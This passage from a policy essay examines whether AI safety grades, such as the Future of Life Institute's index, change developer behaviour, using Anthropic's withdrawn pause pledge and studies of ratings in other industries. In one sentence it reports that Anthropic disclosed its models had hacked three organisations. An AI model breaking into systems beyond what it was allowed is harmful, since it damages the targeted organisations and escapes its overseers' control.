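None of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators is specifically about pause pledges. The closest, on risk analysis, covers whether a company's thresholds trigger specific responses. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, it would make up one twenty-fourth of the total. If they had then cut Anthropic from an A to an F on that indicator because of the pledge, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.17 points, to 2.49, and it would still have come first with a C+.

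Reviewers could have gone further and failed Anthropic on the whole safety frameworks domain, but they would have had to ignore everything else in the policy. Anthropic's overall score would then have dropped to about 2.2, a C, moving it down one place to just behind OpenAI's 2.28.

SaferAI's method has the same weakness. If its 65 criteria counted equally, a company that went from full marks to zero for its promise to halt development would lose about 1.5 percentage points from its overall score. It could regain those points by describing its risk committee in more detail.

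Averaging lets a company make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. This is reasonable for many of the indicators. A company with poor watermarking and good privacy protections may deserve a middling grade for the two combined. But a pause pledge is supposed to apply when the other safeguards have failed, so having more of those safeguards doesn't replace it.

A grader could deal with this by capping the overall grade of any company without a pause pledge, or by listing withdrawn promises beside the grade. A cap would show more clearly what the graders value, but the grade would then depend heavily on one contested judgement. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument about competitors would think the cap punished honesty. A list avoids that problem, and the institute's written findings already come close to one.

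### Whether anyone restored a pledge

Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, the same month as the index, so it is probably too early to be a response to the index. Anthropic kept the separate section of industry-wide recommendations and the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

Companies have instead supported pausing together. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each wanted other well-resourced developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The institute objects that the companies did not say what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

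Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

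These proposals fit the reason Anthropic gave in February, because a law that binds every American developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful alone. They also partly answer GovAI's criticism that the company was not pushing hard enough for regulation. But they do not restore the old pledge. Anthropic would have to follow them only if Congress passed them, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would end whether or not the safeguards were ready, while the old pledge had no time limit.

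The proposals also do not show that the index influenced Anthropic. The institute had asked for a promise from one company, whereas Amodei proposed rules for all companies. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, which gave it a separate reason to support tougher rules.

### Evidence that grades influence AI companies

Max Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also saw increased participation since the early editions as a sign "that they care".

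Tegmark may know about discussions that outsiders cannot see, but he chairs the organisation that produces the index, and the article gives no example of a changed decision. Participation is also a weak measure of influence. It did not rise between the last two editions, and xAI stopped answering after receiving a D.

The grades don't show a general improvement. The eight companies graded in both of the last two editions averaged 1.56 in December and 1.39 in July, and only Meta's score rose. The drop could partly reflect new indicators or stricter reviewers, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were working to raise their scores.

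In the first edition, in November 2024, Meta received an F and xAI received a D-. The following February, Meta published a safety framework and xAI published a draft of one. Both had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by then, so the deadline is a better explanation than the grades.

Later changes are just as hard to attribute. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 report covers Meta's and xAI's frameworks and the fuller disclosure by xAI and Z.ai since the previous edition. In July 2026 the institute wrote that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The grader's own account therefore suggests that the law was a likely cause.

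Z.ai is the clearest case of a company that didn't act on its grades. It has appeared in all four editions, answered the survey and promised at Seoul to publish a framework, yet it still had none in July 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba also hadn't published one after repeated low grades, though they had never promised to.

Whistleblowing policies offer no better evidence that grades change conduct. According to the institute's July 2025 report, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and it did so after the press revealed non-disparagement terms that limited what departing staff could say about the company. No company appears to have said that it published a whistleblowing policy or a framework because of a bad grade.

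Companies wrote new disclosures specifically for Stanford's index in 2024, which remains the best evidence that a grader can change what companies do. But a company loses little by publishing a fact about computing power, while Anthropic would have to give up revenue and perhaps its lead to keep a pause pledge.

A company's own rules can affect its conduct more than a grade does if product launches depend on them. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters against biological misuse, which it needed to meet its own standard for more capable models. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the mechanism is plausible. Staff who cannot release a model without a working filter have a strong reason to build one, while a low grade does not block a launch.

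Outside review may also have more influence than a grade. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on AI systems automating research. It published one review of the text it first received and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. The reviewers were discussing a specific analysis with the company that wrote it, and outsiders can compare the two versions to see what changed. This doesn't prove that METR's comments caused the changes.

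### What happened in other industries

Researchers have better evidence from industries where they could compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, or measure results without relying on the grader.

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred American companies that received environmental ratings from KLD, a firm that advised socially responsible investors. In the early 2000s KLD expanded its coverage from about 650 companies to about 3,000, so many companies got their first rating for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Chatterji and Toffel tracked the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government. Companies with poor first ratings later improved more than the others, especially if they were in heavily regulated industries or had cheap ways to improve.

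In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Inspection scores rose, and customers responded to the grades, with revenue increasing by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and falling by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food poisoning dropped by 20%.

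For years this was among the best-known evidence that grades can protect the public. But in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found that better data did not support the finding that grading reduced admissions. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions were already unusually high. They then fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the original study can no longer support the claim that grades prevented a fifth of serious cases.

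In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons that performed heart bypass operations. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues used national Medicare data from 1987 to 1994 to compare elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led surgeons and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, who were most likely to die and worsen their results. The researchers concluded that, on balance, care became more expensive and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest.

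These studies suggest that ratings can change conduct, though perhaps not in the way the public wanted. The salmonella outbreak also shows the risk of inferring cause from timing. Jin and Leslie had a comparison group and hospital records, and their result on admissions still did not hold up. Meta's publication of a framework three months after receiving an F is much weaker evidence that grades change conduct.

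### Whether AI companies would respond in the same way

Several features of these industries made a response more likely, and only some of them apply to AI:

| What encouraged a response | Does it apply to AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Customers saw the grade when they were choosing | Rarely; buyers have to look for it |
| Companies had cheap ways to improve | Yes for publishing policies, no for pausing |
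| Regulators could already act against poor performers | Increasingly, in California and the EU |
| Inspectors could check the facts themselves | Mostly not; graders rely on published documents |

Customers are probably the weakest source of pressure. A diner in Los Angeles who saw a C could walk to the restaurant next door, but a business that has built its products on one company's model would find it much harder to switch. The harm that the AI Safety Index mainly focuses on would also fall largely on people who never bought the product. Investors and prospective staff may care more, but there is little evidence about how either group uses the grades.

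Competition also weakens the effect of grades. Fortune (2025) reported that Tegmark blames the low grades on a lack of regulation that lets the AI race override safety precautions. Anthropic gives almost the same reason for dropping its pledge. If they are right, a better grade alone will not make up for the ground a company loses to its rivals by pausing.

The surgeons' response is a particular danger for AI. A developer that wants a better grade could test its models less thoroughly for dangerous abilities, or set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them. GovAI saw a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Graders can reduce this risk by giving credit for finding and reporting problems, but they would need access to internal test results to know what a company left out.

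A better test of the index's influence would follow Chatterji and Toffel in recording what companies do before their first grade and comparing them afterwards with similar ungraded companies. Mistral would be a difficult test case because the institute first graded it, with an F, in July 2026, a month before the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine companies. If Mistral now publishes the framework it promised at Seoul, it would be hard to tell whether it had responded to the grade or to the law.
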